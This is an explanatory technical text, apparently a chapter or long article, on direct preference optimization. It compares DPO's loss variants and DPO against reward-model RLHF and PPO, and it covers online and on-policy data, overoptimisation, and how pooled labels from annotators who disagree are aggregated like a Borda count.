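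Developers usually discard pairs that annotators label as ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for ties. The one in the table, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that annotators notice a difference only above a threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\log 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time, and at a reward gap of 2 the better one wins 71 per cent of comparisons, ties 25 per cent and loses 4 per cent. Training on a "tie" label pulls the margin back towards zero. In translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs to plain DPO as if they had winners kept the policy closer to the reference policy but made its output worse. Adding the same pairs with the tie-aware losses did not make the output worse. The researchers did not measure displacement, but pairs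 of near-identical refusals seem like natural candidates for the "tie" label.

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that people compare two segments of behaviour by their regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people compare total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed the regret model. In a maze where each step has a reward of $-1$, three steps towards the exit and three steps away from it both total $-3$, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. But the steps away also add three steps to the remaining route, so their regret is 6, against 0 for the steps towards the exit. The regret model therefore predicts that nearly everyone prefers the steps towards the exit. The 2022 paper also proves that regret-based preferences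 identify the reward function well enough to recover the best behaviour.

In reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\beta$, the regret of an action under the best policy is $-\beta\log\pi^*$. Summing this regret over a segment and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives the loss in the table (the full version can also discount later steps). For complete answers to the same prompt, the regret of each answer is the best achievable total reward minus its own total. The best total is the same for both answers and cancels, so regret and total reward predict the same choices. They can predict different choices in robotics and games, where people compare fragments that start and end in different places.

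### Results when every loss is tuned

Most of these papers report that their own loss beats DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested eight losses, starting from the same fine-tuned models, and tuned each one, usually over at least six values of $\beta$ and several learning rates. The table shows the four losses that compare the two responses directly. The first results column gives the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, the second gives results on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, and the last gives the range of the best $\beta$ over six combinations of model and task.

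| Loss | Summaries | Arena-Hard | Best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 0.5 to 20 |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% | 0.001 to 0.7 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 2 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. On Mistral 7B, SimPO led on Arena-Hard and IPO led on AlpacaEval 2. The best $\beta$ for IPO was 0.001 in three of the six settings, which puts its target gap at 500, so large that the finite target probably restrained training very little.

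Tuning changed the scores more than the choice among these four did. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a $\beta$ to ORPO, which originally had none, and adjusting it raised the summary win rate by 7 points. The same change raised it by 43 points for ASFT, a related loss. They also found that ORPO did better without single-stage training, its main selling point. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original single-stage version had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, while supervised fine-tuning followed by the preference term alone reached 24.1 per cent, close to DPO's 23.4.

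The other four losses, including ASFT, score each response separately. Even after tuning, they all did worse than the four pairwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, though results on the 3B model were mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, they reached only 13.5 to 17.3 per cent on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate scoring uses up the model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, while pairwise losses are unaffected by such shifts. If they are right, the same insensitivity that permits likelihood displacement also helps make DPO effective. KTO also scores responses separately, but the comparison did not include it.

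SimPO's results were very different in an untuned comparison. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 alternatives. At 1.5 billion parameters, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, which scored 49.8 per cent, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2 per cent. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for DPO. Li concludes that rankings reverse with scale.

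The settings are a more likely cause of the poor result. Li ran SimPO with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5. With these values, the logit reaches zero only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly set the margin to half of $\beta$, which requires a factor of only 1.6. Part of the gain at 7 billion parameters also came from formatting, since SimPO's answers followed the format that the strict marking required.

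The study leaves open the possibility that some alternatives improve on DPO. ORPO and DPOP both scored about 4 points above DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 19 alternatives with five runs each. Li also found that the random seed was not passed to the component that shuffles the data, so many of the repeated runs were less independent than they appeared. After the fault was fixed, new runs of five methods produced the same ranking.

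*SimPER* (2025) counts one setting to tune for IPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO, so a developer who gives each method the same number of tuning runs searches KTO's settings least thoroughly. Lambert warns that SimPO and ORPO are more sensitive than DPO to the learning rate, and that the choice of data usually matters more than small differences between losses. A developer has a practical reason to switch from DPO if the data contain unpaired ratings or many ties, or if preferred responses are visibly losing probability. A published improvement of two or three points over DPO is a weak reason to switch unless DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate were tuned as thoroughly as the other method's settings.

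## How direct training compares with an explicit reward model

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it also produces worse policies. The results have varied with the task, the source of the preference pairs and how carefully each group tuned the method it compared with DPO.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was given the openings of film reviews and trained to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so the researchers knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores. Since that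 version didn't rely on a learned reward model, its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. It preferred DPO's summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent, with each method at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the word choices are). At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

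People also compared the Reddit summaries directly and preferred DPO's to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, and 47 per cent when they didn't. On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but that was only 65 per cent of the time for this comparison. The judgements are therefore fairly noisy, which makes a result as close as 54 to 46 uncertain.

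The third task, dialogue, did not really test PPO. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues, but the only PPO model they had for comparison was a public one that they could not get to beat the base Pythia 2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest ("best of 128"). DPO matched or beat this method with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

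### PPO with more tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO's poor results came from poor implementations. They found three changes that improved its results: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one. On APPS, a set of programming problems, CodeLlama 34B solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems within five attempts before any reinforcement learning. Basic PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0 per cent. Adding the three changes one after another raised it to 38.1, 42.3 and 44.4 per cent.

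When both methods were used to train Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, the tuned PPO beat DPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred PPO's answer in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a harder programming benchmark, PPO raised CodeLlama 34B's score from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while DPO lowered it to zero because the model produced only meaningless fragments.

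The programming results are weak evidence about reward models learned from preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the code against test cases. DPO's score of exactly zero also looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. Still, accurate labels alone were not enough to make DPO succeed on APPS. When Xu and colleagues used DPO with new pairs labelled by the same test cases, the 34B model's score on introductory problems fell from 38.6 to 34.2 per cent.

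### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset. In a variant of an example by Xu and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, but annotators compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, preferring $y_1$ 88 per cent of the time. The reference policy rarely generates $y_3$, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | $\pi(y_1)$ | $\pi(y_2)$ | $\pi(y_3)$ | DPO loss | KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
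|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 |
| S | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| T | 0.10 | almost 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 3.89 |

S and T have the same probability ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so both reach the lowest possible DPO loss. Yet T answers nine times out of ten with $y_3$, a response that no annotator has seen and that the reference policy almost never produces. The data don't rule out T, so whether training produces S or T depends on how the network generalises from $y_1$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$.

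Two-stage RLHF has no labels for $y_3$ either, but its reward model still scores $y_3$, and PPO measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which would include $y_3$. If the reward model scores $y_3$ the same as $y_1$, the best policy is S. T would be best only if the reward model scored $y_3$ above $y_1$ by 0.61. That error is not very large, so the KL penalty gives only modest protection at this $\beta$.

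Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can produce are a strict subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. To show that the subset is strict, they use a reference policy that gives $y_3$ zero probability, which no reward can raise. If the reference policy gives $y_3$ any probability above zero, T is the best policy for its own implicit reward, which fits the labels perfectly well. In that case the two methods have the same possible solutions, and any difference in practice must come from which solutions each method tends to find.

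Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the same problem through coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses drawn from the reference policy. How far this error can hurt the trained policy depends on the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, because a policy that favours rare responses relies on reward estimates that the data barely test. With $J$ for the average reward minus the KL penalty, they prove

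$$
J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad
J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).
$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ bounds the ratio over every policy, while $C_{\text{near}}$ bounds it only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF has the smaller constant, $C_{\text{near}}$, because its policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the average reward can rise by at most $2R$, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because nothing bounds the implicit reward of a response outside the data.

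For language models, $C_{\text{all}}$ is so large that DPO's guarantee is vacuous. If there are $10^{500}$ possible responses, the reference policy gives the least likely one a probability of at most $10^{-500}$, so a policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of at least $10^{500}$. RLHF's guarantee can be nearly vacuous too. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the divergence is 20, which still allows a response with probability 0.5 to be more than $10^{17}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. The theorems show that RLHF has the better worst case, but not how large the difference will be.

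The worst case also leaves out helpful generalisation. Song and colleagues give an example in which the logit of $y_2$ is always midway between those of $y_1$ and $y_3$, and all three responses start equally likely. Suppose annotators compare only $y_2$ and $y_3$, and prefer $y_2$. If DPO raises the log-odds of $y_2$ over $y_3$ by 1, the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The preferred response has become less likely, which is likelihood displacement, but the lost probability has moved to $y_1$. If $y_1$ is the best of the three, DPO has made the best response the most likely one, even though annotators never compared it with another response.

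Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing penalty on KL divergence, measured on unlabelled responses generated by the policy during training. It needs no reward model. In summarisation with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO results in the same setting were still better, so the missing penalty explains only part of the gap.

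### Pairs from the current policy

A developer can also constrain those responses by collecting labels for them. In iterative DPO, the developer trains for a round, samples new responses from the updated policy, labels them and trains again. Online DPO does this for every batch. If training had produced policy T, most of the new pairs would contain $y_3$, and the developer would soon learn from the labels whether $y_3$ was good enough to justify the probability T gave it.

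People cannot label fast enough for online DPO, so the labels usually come from a reward model or another language model, and the developer loses much of what DPO saved. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that online DPO with a reward model has effectively the same objective as two-stage RLHF once the samples cover the policy's responses. In their experiments, the two methods gained nearly the same reward for a given KL divergence.

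Fresh pairs helped a great deal in a safety experiment by Xu and colleagues. After DPO on an existing safety dataset, Llama 2 7B gave safe answers only 55.4 per cent of the time. The starting model had been trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, and its own answers were very different from those in the pairs. Fine-tuning it first on the safe responses raised the figure to 71.8 per cent, and four rounds of iterative DPO on fresh pairs raised it to 99.9 per cent. PPO reached 99.5 per cent, and its answers were considerably more helpful.

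On-policy data can also make results worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, using either the fixed responses in UltraFeedback or each model's own responses. The same small ranking model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
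|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained most from training on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr started from supervised fine-tuning alone and needed training on the fixed pairs first. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses, although its scores were all so low that the differences may not mean much.

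Sun and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training, in which a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and a better model then needs high-quality responses to improve further. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs added 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback added 12.7. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data added 3.0.

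They also propose a test that takes little compute. The labelling model compares the policy's own responses with those in the dataset, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. The policy's responses won 62 per cent of the time for Llama 3, 40 per cent for Zephyr and 23 per cent for Phi-2. The test gave the right choice for all three starting models. It failed once, after Zephyr had been through a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58 per cent of the comparisons, but training on the dataset's pairs still helped more. A simpler reading is that a model learns little from choosing between two bad answers.

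### Why a reward model might help

Any advantage is puzzling when a reward model labels the fresh pairs, because the reward model learned only from the original human labels, which DPO could have used directly. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing those labels cannot add information about what annotators prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the true optimum. They then compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. The offline version ran DPO on the human labels. The online version trained a reward model on the same labels from the same starting model, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model scored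 highest and lowest. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates.

The online version did clearly better, although the researchers had spent a lot of time tuning the offline one. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the human labels.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the training set with more prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the training pairs came from one fine-tuned model, which counts against the idea that reward models benefit from more varied data. Better control of the KL divergence cannot fully explain the advantage either, because both versions used the same regularisation, and adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO in earlier work had not closed the gap.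 Swamy and colleagues accept that each of these factors may still contribute.

The remaining explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the annotators' standard is simple, a reward model may learn it from fewer labels than a policy network of the same size would need to learn the best behavior under that standard. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

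A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simple. The other experiments also fit the hypothesis, but the researchers arrived at it partly by ruling out alternatives, and they used small models on only one task. The hypothesis predicts that an explicit reward model has little or no advantage when a good answer is as hard to recognise as to write.

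In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi and colleagues instead examine how the comparison depends on which network is too limited. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy network cannot express the best policy, RLHF does better, which agrees with the earlier result that DPO projects the reward onto what the policy can express. In the reverse case, DPO does better because RLHF optimises against a distorted reward. When both networks have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. They also construct a case in which the true reward depends on only a few features and RLHF needs far fewer labels than DPO to learn it. This supports Swamy and colleagues' idea that simple rewards favour the two-stage method.

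### Implicit rewards on new responses

If reward models learn more from the same labels, they should also score unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer on the same data: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probability served as the score, and a DPO policy with its implicit reward. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human labels best and the DPO policy worst. The ranking was the same when they used each scorer to pick the best of many new summaries. So building the score from token probabilities reduced accuracy, and measuring it against the reference policy reduced it further.

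The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a different kind of generalisation, to prompts that ask for different styles. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, varying properties such as formality and technicality. They then wrote four versions of each task's prompt, so that a different answer was right for each version. For example, a terse, formal answer was right for a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a chatty one was right for a request for a talk to teenagers.

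The Tülu 3 project built both a reward model and a DPO policy on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly, and the DPO policy's implicit reward ranked 55.4 per cent correctly. In choosing the right answer out of four, the reward model scored 39.3 per cent and the implicit reward 31.1 per cent. A scorer that always ranked the four answers in the same order, whatever the prompt, would get exactly 50 per cent of pairs and 25 per cent of four-way choices right, only a little below the implicit reward's scores.

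The benchmark's other DPO model, Zephyr, did about as badly, but both DPO models ranked the answers fairly consistently when Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. The models' preferences seem stable but only weakly responsive to what the user wants. Reward models also have a lot of room to improve, since the best one scored only 70 per cent on pairs. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, which may have exaggerated the differences in style.

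A policy can be good even if its implicit reward is poor. A developer who uses DPO to produce a chatbot doesn't need the implicit reward after training. But the results are a reason to be careful about using a DPO policy to label new data.

### Training for too long

A policy that trains against a reward model for too long starts to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight fall in quality late in their dialogue training run and asked whether DPO had an equivalent problem.

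He and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO using a reward model, on Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-5.2 as judge. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference policy, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range they tested. At the same small KL divergence, though, DPO had the higher win rate.

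Policies S and T show that equally accurate policies can differ in quality. Both rank $y_1$ above $y_2$ equally well, but T mostly answers with $y_3$, which developers could discover only by sampling its responses. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop a DPO run because it is measured on responses the policy didn't write. Developers need to judge the policy's own responses. DPO's advantage at small divergences also makes sense, because a policy that has barely changed still writes text like that in the dataset, where human labels are more reliable than a reward model's estimates.

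The size of the fall depends on the settings. In one run for which He and colleagues give exact figures, DPO peaked at 84.7 per cent and ended at 84.4 per cent. The online methods also got worse when their KL penalty was weak, and their policies' implicit rewards eventually disagreed with held-out human labels more often than they agreed.

When every method was tuned, neither family was consistently ahead. On the dialogues, DPO's win rate was 84.3 per cent, compared with 80.9 for PPO and 81.6 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 69.1 per cent, PPO 72.5 and GRPO 74.2.

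Ultra-DPO, their own method, scored 87.8 and 78.4 per cent on these two tests. It adds a term to DPO that uses the implicit reward to score the policy's fresh samples. The gradient of this term is proportional to

$$
(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],
$$

where $\beta_1$ is the usual $\beta$ in the DPO loss and $\beta_2$ sets a KL penalty on the samples. If $\beta_2$ is larger, the term pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, as HyPO does. If $\beta_1$ is larger, it pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

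Song and colleagues got better results by pulling the policy back toward the reference policy, while He and colleagues got their best results by moving it further away. This is probably because Song and colleagues started with policies that had drifted a long way, while He and colleagues had already tuned $\beta_1$ to keep theirs close. But with $\beta_2$ near zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

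### Use in current models

Open models released in 2025 used direct preference training at different stages, usually alongside reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta put a light DPO stage last for Llama 4, after online reinforcement learning, to fix minor problems with response quality. It warned that too much fine-tuning or DPO beforehand could restrict what the model explores during reinforcement learning. Alibaba had used DPO for Qwen 2.5 in 2024, but its report on Qwen 3 describes only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from larger models.

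The source of the pairs has also changed. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a large Qwen 3 model generated the preferred response and a very small one generated the rejected response, with no annotator choosing between them. Hugging Face made pairs the same way for SmolLM3 and trained on them with a variant of DPO. These pairs are entirely off-policy, but the preferred responses come from a stronger model than the one being trained, a case where Sun and colleagues would expect fixed data to work well.

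## What a single policy learns from annotators who disagree

DPO and two-stage RLHF both fit one reward, implicit or explicit, to labels from many people. When those people want different things, fitting the reward combines their preferences as a vote would, and the loss function determines the voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training applies such rules, most notably the Borda count, even when its designers intend to stay neutral.

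Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, worked out what this means for DPO. They divide annotators into types. Everyone of type $u$ has the same reward function $r_u$ and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, but different types have different rewards. A pooled label comes from a random person, so the probability that it favours $y$ over $y'$ is (leaving out the prompt)

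$$
p(y\succ y')=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma\big(r_u(y)-r_u(y')\big)\big].
$$

They want the policy that maximises the average reward across people, $\bar r(y)=\mathbb{E}_u[r_u(y)]$, minus the usual KL penalty. DPO would find that policy if the probability above equalled $\sigma\big(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')\big)$. The two generally differ because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so applying it to the difference in average rewards doesn't give the average of people's individual probabilities.

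### A mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators

One of the paper's examples has two equally common types and three responses.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the pooled labels, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5 per cent of the time and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 52.0 per cent of the time. If the population followed the Bradley–Terry model, $y_1$ would beat $y_2$ 55.5 per cent of the time, but it wins only 49.8 per cent. The pooled preferences therefore don't fit the model, and their triangle-curl is positive, even though each annotator's preferences fit it perfectly.

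With unlimited labels, DPO settles where the pushes on every response balance. The push on a pair is proportional, as before, to the annotators' true rate minus the policy's predicted rate. If the pairs consist of independent draws from the dataset's distribution $\mu$, and the policy can adjust every probability separately, the balance for a response $y$ is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]=b(y),
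$$

where $b(y)$ is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher implicit reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved this for reward models in 2023, and it carries over because the loss is the same.

DPO uses only the order of the responses by Borda count, whereas IPO uses the count itself as the reward. DPO's implicit reward ranks the responses in that order, so those with the highest Borda counts gain most relative to the reference policy. With a single type of annotator, the Borda count and the annotators' reward rank the responses identically, so this causes no problem.

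### The medium-length summary

Suppose three equally common types of annotator judge summaries. Type A strongly favours long ones, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers a medium length. The last two columns show policies with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$.

| Length | A | B | C | Average reward | Borda count | Best policy for the average | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
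| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 | 49.1% | 31.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 | 1.8% | 36.2% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 | 49.1% | 31.9% |

Types A and C each choose medium over short 73.1 per cent of the time, and type B does so 4.7 per cent of the time. The average is 50.3 per cent, so medium narrowly beats short, and by symmetry it beats long by the same margin. B's preference for short is three times as strong as the other types' preference for medium, but B can only express it by choosing short almost every time.

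These pooled labels happen to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the medium length 0.013 ahead of the other two. The triangle-curl is therefore zero. A developer who tested the data for violations of the model would find none, even though DPO ranks the lengths differently from the average reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same effect as a change in people's weights. They assume that rewards are linear in some features of a response and that the feature differences within pairs are normally distributed. The pooled fit then points along a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over their choices. Someone who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, and someone who makes the same choice 98 per cent of the time on every pair has a weight of about 0.02.

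As a person's preference grows stronger, their weight in the fit falls only in inverse proportion, so their pull on the result levels off but does not vanish. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most. The levelling off can still do a lot of harm. In their example, 70 per cent of people prefer a response to its alternative by 1, and the other 30 per cent prefer the alternative by $M$. The average reward gap is negative once $M$ exceeds 2.33, but the response still wins at least 51 per cent of the pooled comparisons, however large $M$ becomes.

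### The other responses in the dataset

The Borda count scores a response against the other responses in the dataset, so changing the mix of alternatives can change the ranking. In the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, $y_2$ narrowly beats $y_1$ in a direct comparison, but $y_1$ does better against $y_3$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common, DPO ranks $y_2$ first when $y_3$ makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, and $y_1$ first when $y_3$ makes up 4 per cent. The ranking changes even though $y_3$ is no annotator's favourite and no annotator has changed their opinion of $y_1$ or $y_2$.

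More data would not help, since this calculation already assumes unlimited labels and full coverage. Iterative DPO changes the alternatives every round, so the Borda counts can shift even if the annotators stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party as three types, and estimated each type's rewards from how often it chose each answer. In 306 questions, or 20 per cent, some change from uniform sampling would alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would alter the top answer. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

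For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20 per cent of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

The survey analysis shows that real differences of opinion are large enough to matter, but it probably doesn't show how often they matter for chatbots. Respondents picked one option from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the pairwise comparisons are hypothetical. On most questions, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking, which Shirali and colleagues suggest may be because the parties often answered alike.

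### Why anonymous labels are not enough

A better loss cannot solve the problem if the labels are anonymous. Consider two populations that compare $y$ with $y'$.

| Population | Share of people | Chance of choosing $y$ | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 100% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Divided | 75% | 73% | 0.99 |
| | 25% | 1% | $-4.60$ |

The pooled rate in the divided population is $0.75\times0.73+0.25\times0.01=0.55$, the same as in the united one. But the divided population's average reward gap is $-0.40$, which favours $y'$. If each person gives one label, each population produces a stream of independent labels, of which 55 per cent favour $y$. No algorithm can distinguish the two streams, so none can rank the responses correctly for both populations.

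Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for at least two responses, at least two types and any continuous model of choice. No algorithm can beat chance at finding the average-reward ranking with a number of labels that depends only on the average rewards. Their simplest proof takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by $\gamma$, and adds people who are indifferent to everything until the original members make up $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but as $\gamma$ grows, almost every label becomes a coin flip. The same happens when the original population has the opposite ranking.

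The theorem allows any mixture of preferences, so restricting the mixture can avoid its conclusion. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average reward. If two responses have the same average, the symmetric spread of reward gaps means each is preferred exactly 50 per cent of the time, and raising one response's average can only increase its share.

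Their sign estimator uses this fact. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of the labels that the model ranks wrongly, so it follows majorities and ignores their size. They tested it on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones, without requiring symmetry. The standard fit disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12 per cent of comparisons, and the sign estimator on 8 per cent. It would fail on the divided population above, where a small group has a very strong preference, and still choose the medium-length summary.

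### Two labels from the same person

Developers can do more if they record which labels came from the same annotator, even without knowing anything else about that person. Shirali and colleagues use such data to correct DPO's approximation. Write $\Delta_u=r_u(y)-r_u(y')$ for a type's reward gap, $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap and $V$ for the variance of the gap across people. A Taylor expansion around the average gives

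$$
\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.
$$

DPO keeps only the first term. First-order corrected DPO replaces $\bar\Delta$ with the policy's margin $h=\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')$, multiplies the correction by a strength $\alpha$, and maximises the likelihood of the labels as before. The theory suggests $\alpha=1$, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO.

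The variance has to come from the linked labels. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a random person, asked twice, chooses $y$ both times, and $J_2$ the probability that he or she chooses $y$ and then $y'$. Their sum is the ordinary rate at which people choose $y$. If everyone had the same preferences, $J_1$ would be the square of that rate, so any excess measures disagreement:

$$
V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.
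$$

The denominator converts a variance in choice probabilities into a variance in rewards. Annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice, because a separate model learns to predict joint choices from records in which one annotator judged two different pairs. The developer then enters the same pair as both of the model's inputs. The paper proves that, without linked labels, no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over single records can recover $V$.

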